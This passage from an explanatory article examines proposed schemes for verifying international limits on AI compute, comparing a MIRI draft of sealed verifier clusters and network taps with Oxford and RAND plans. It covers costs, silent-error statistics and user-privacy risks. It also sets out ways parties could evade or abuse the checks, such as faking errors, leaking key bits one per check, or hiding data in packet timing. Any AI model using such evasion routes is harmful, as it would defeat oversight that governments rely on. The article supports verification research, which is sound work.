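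The rate of mismatches would already help inspectors judge whether silent errors caused them. In his example, each request takes about one GPU-second, so a sample of 3,000 takes 50 minutes of GPU time. The 2026 blueprint estimates that a GPU makes a silent error at most about once in 10,000 hours. If such errors are independent, the chance of finding even one in the sample is at most about 1 in 12,000. Several mismatches in one day would therefore need another explanation, such as a defective chip, which inspectors could remove and test.

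A full training step takes far more computation. One that runs for 47 seconds on 16,384 GPUs uses about 214 GPU-hours. In 300 such steps, the verifier should expect between one and six innocent errors, so a single mismatch would prove very little.

A wrong entry in the operator's records is easier to resolve. If the operator logged the wrong software version, the clusters can repeat the work with the right one, and the numbers should then match exactly. They are unlikely to match if the operator invented the error as an excuse.

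The verifier can also abuse faults. Its cluster could deliberately cause a disagreement on some checks and not others, leaking one bit of secret information per check. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

### Cost, timing and the Oxford and RAND schemes

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. He also wants it to be deployable in weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the system to test whether it meets these requirements. He presents the draft as his current best idea and asks experts to find its mistakes, including in basics such as how to install the taps securely and power them.

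A year earlier, in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues published a similar plan from the University of Oxford in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Purpose-built devices in the network would commit to all traffic. The parties would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where they would open the commitments and test the contents. An alternative version would get the commitments from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips. The *TEE.fail* attack, which Georgia Tech demonstrated three months later, weakens the case for that version, although the plan assumes that both sides inspect and continuously monitor the hardware.

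The Oxford and MIRI designs differ mainly in where sensitive data go. In the MIRI draft, the data never leave the operator's site, even when encrypted, but every site needs its own sealed clusters. Cankaya concedes that each additional cluster is another place where secrets could leak. A single neutral data centre would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send their data there, and a successful attack could expose every party's secrets.

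Harack and colleagues think both sides could establish trust in the network devices by testing simple ones together or jointly manufacturing them in older chip factories. The MIRI draft instead has rival processors check each other.

Harack and colleagues estimate that focused work could produce and install network devices in perhaps several months. They say that rules about computation in data centres were not verifiable in 2025, but verification appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their summary table rates such rules as verifiable assuming five years of that effort. They leave open how much the network version would cost at full scale and how long it would take to install.

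They reached this fairly hopeful conclusion from four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

The first assumption rules out relying on large, conspicuous sites, and the last two explain the emphasis on privacy. But the conclusion also depends on a fifth assumption, that governments want verification enough to pay for it and allow the equipment into their data centres.

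Baker and colleagues at RAND set an easier target, which is to oversee uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors, such as power meters, combined with partial re-execution
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
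6. national intelligence

They conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance in this way if research progresses, but their summary gives no date. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect the first three layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. The hardest problem for taps is proving from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. The most thorough version would tap every connection between chips, which requires new hardware because the fastest connections are proprietary and closely integrated with the chips. Taps farther from the chips capture less traffic and might mainly support re-execution.

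The last three layers could start soonest because they need little new technology. They rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for an early Gemini paper. But a secret project could involve fewer people, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number further.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors both send their evidence to secure computers for analysis, so someone who compromised those computers could undermine both layers. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would be unaffected.

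### What the sealed clusters could leak

Hashes reveal almost nothing about the content of the traffic, but their number and timing show how much traffic there was and when. The operator can delay and batch the hashes to hide short-term patterns, but too much delay would stop the verifier from matching the traffic to particular chips and hours. If the operator also labels ranges of hashes by type, such as replies or file transfers, it reveals more about its business.

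The larger risk is inside the clusters, where the verifier's own programmable machines process users' conversations, training data and complete models. Cankaya says that leaks of even a few bits could matter there. At 3,000 checks a day, one pass-or-fail answer per check can reveal 3,000 bits a day, enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. A verifier free to choose the test program could use each check to learn one bit of a key. The simple processors in the draft can therefore check that both sides have signed a program before running it.

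Cankaya's notes on earlier work give an idea of how far others have tested the safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | Secrets hidden in a verdict | Arms-control researchers built similar systems for measurements of nuclear warheads |
| Operator's copy of all outgoing data | Secrets sent along with hashes or verdicts | The optical parts are ordinary products, but the complete arrangement still needs testing and trial attacks |
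| Active warden | Messages hidden in packet headers and timing | Rice University researchers built one on a programmable switch; nobody has built the simpler fixed-hardware version |
| Comparison of different machines | One compromised machine | A prototype compared 30 processor cores, but all were identical |
| Memory wiping | Models or user data left in memory | Amodo Design has done early experiments |
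| Radio jamming and power-line filters | Leaks through physical side channels | The proposed jamming still needs a demonstration; suitable filters exist only as low-volume products |

The warhead systems are an encouraging precedent for the fixed answer format, but their task was much simpler. They compared radiation measurements and gave a yes-or-no answer, whereas an AI verifier's program may have to reassemble network traffic, run a large model and interpret the output.

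The operator's copy is probably the most useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on trusting the verifier's machines. The operator sees every bit that reaches the verifier and can compare it with what its own machine produced. A malicious device might still hide information in the exact timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back before forwarding it. The verifier receives a copy of the forwarded signal, so the operator can't alter the message.

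### From checking training to watching users

The measures above protect the operator and the verifier from each other. Users have less protection, because the same equipment can check what they do with AI.

Cankaya's sample rules include a ban on uses such as covert influence campaigns, fraud and help with chemical or biological weapons. He designs for an operator who secretly runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because he considers this the hardest violation to detect. He argues that a system that can detect it can also detect hidden training. The design therefore includes the ability to examine the meaning of conversations from the start.

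Under a rule that covers only training, the verifier would examine few users' text. At 3,000 checks among 17 billion requests, someone who makes ten requests a day could expect a check about once in 1,500 years. The actual rate would be somewhat higher, because a verifier using a tap that doesn't recognise message boundaries has to open more traffic than it needs.

To enforce a ban on certain uses, a verifier would want to screen a large share of all conversations. If one request in a million asks for help with a weapon, a daily sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including one. The draft requires operators to keep the traffic for as long as the verifier may challenge it, and it lets the parties change the screening program without new hardware. They could also run a new program on old conversations, which Cankaya counts as an advantage because cheaters can't predict what future software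 will detect.

Both parts of such a system already have counterparts in ordinary use. According to Cankaya, about 100 US service providers use one company's network probes to carry out legally ordered wiretaps. Anthropic analyses how people use its Claude models with a system called Clio, which shows staff only high-level summaries and is deliberately not connected to automatic enforcement. A treaty system could operate with or without similar restrictions.

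Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. When verifying a limit on training compute, the parties could also forbid any program that judges what a conversation is about. The clusters would still have to process the text to repeat the work, but would report only whether the result matched. Deleting stored traffic early would leave less for anyone to search later, but it would also rule out the retrospective checks.

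These restrictions would hold only as long as the parties wanted them to. Requiring both sides to sign each program stops either government from secretly adding a search for, say, political dissent, but it doesn't stop the two from agreeing to add one.
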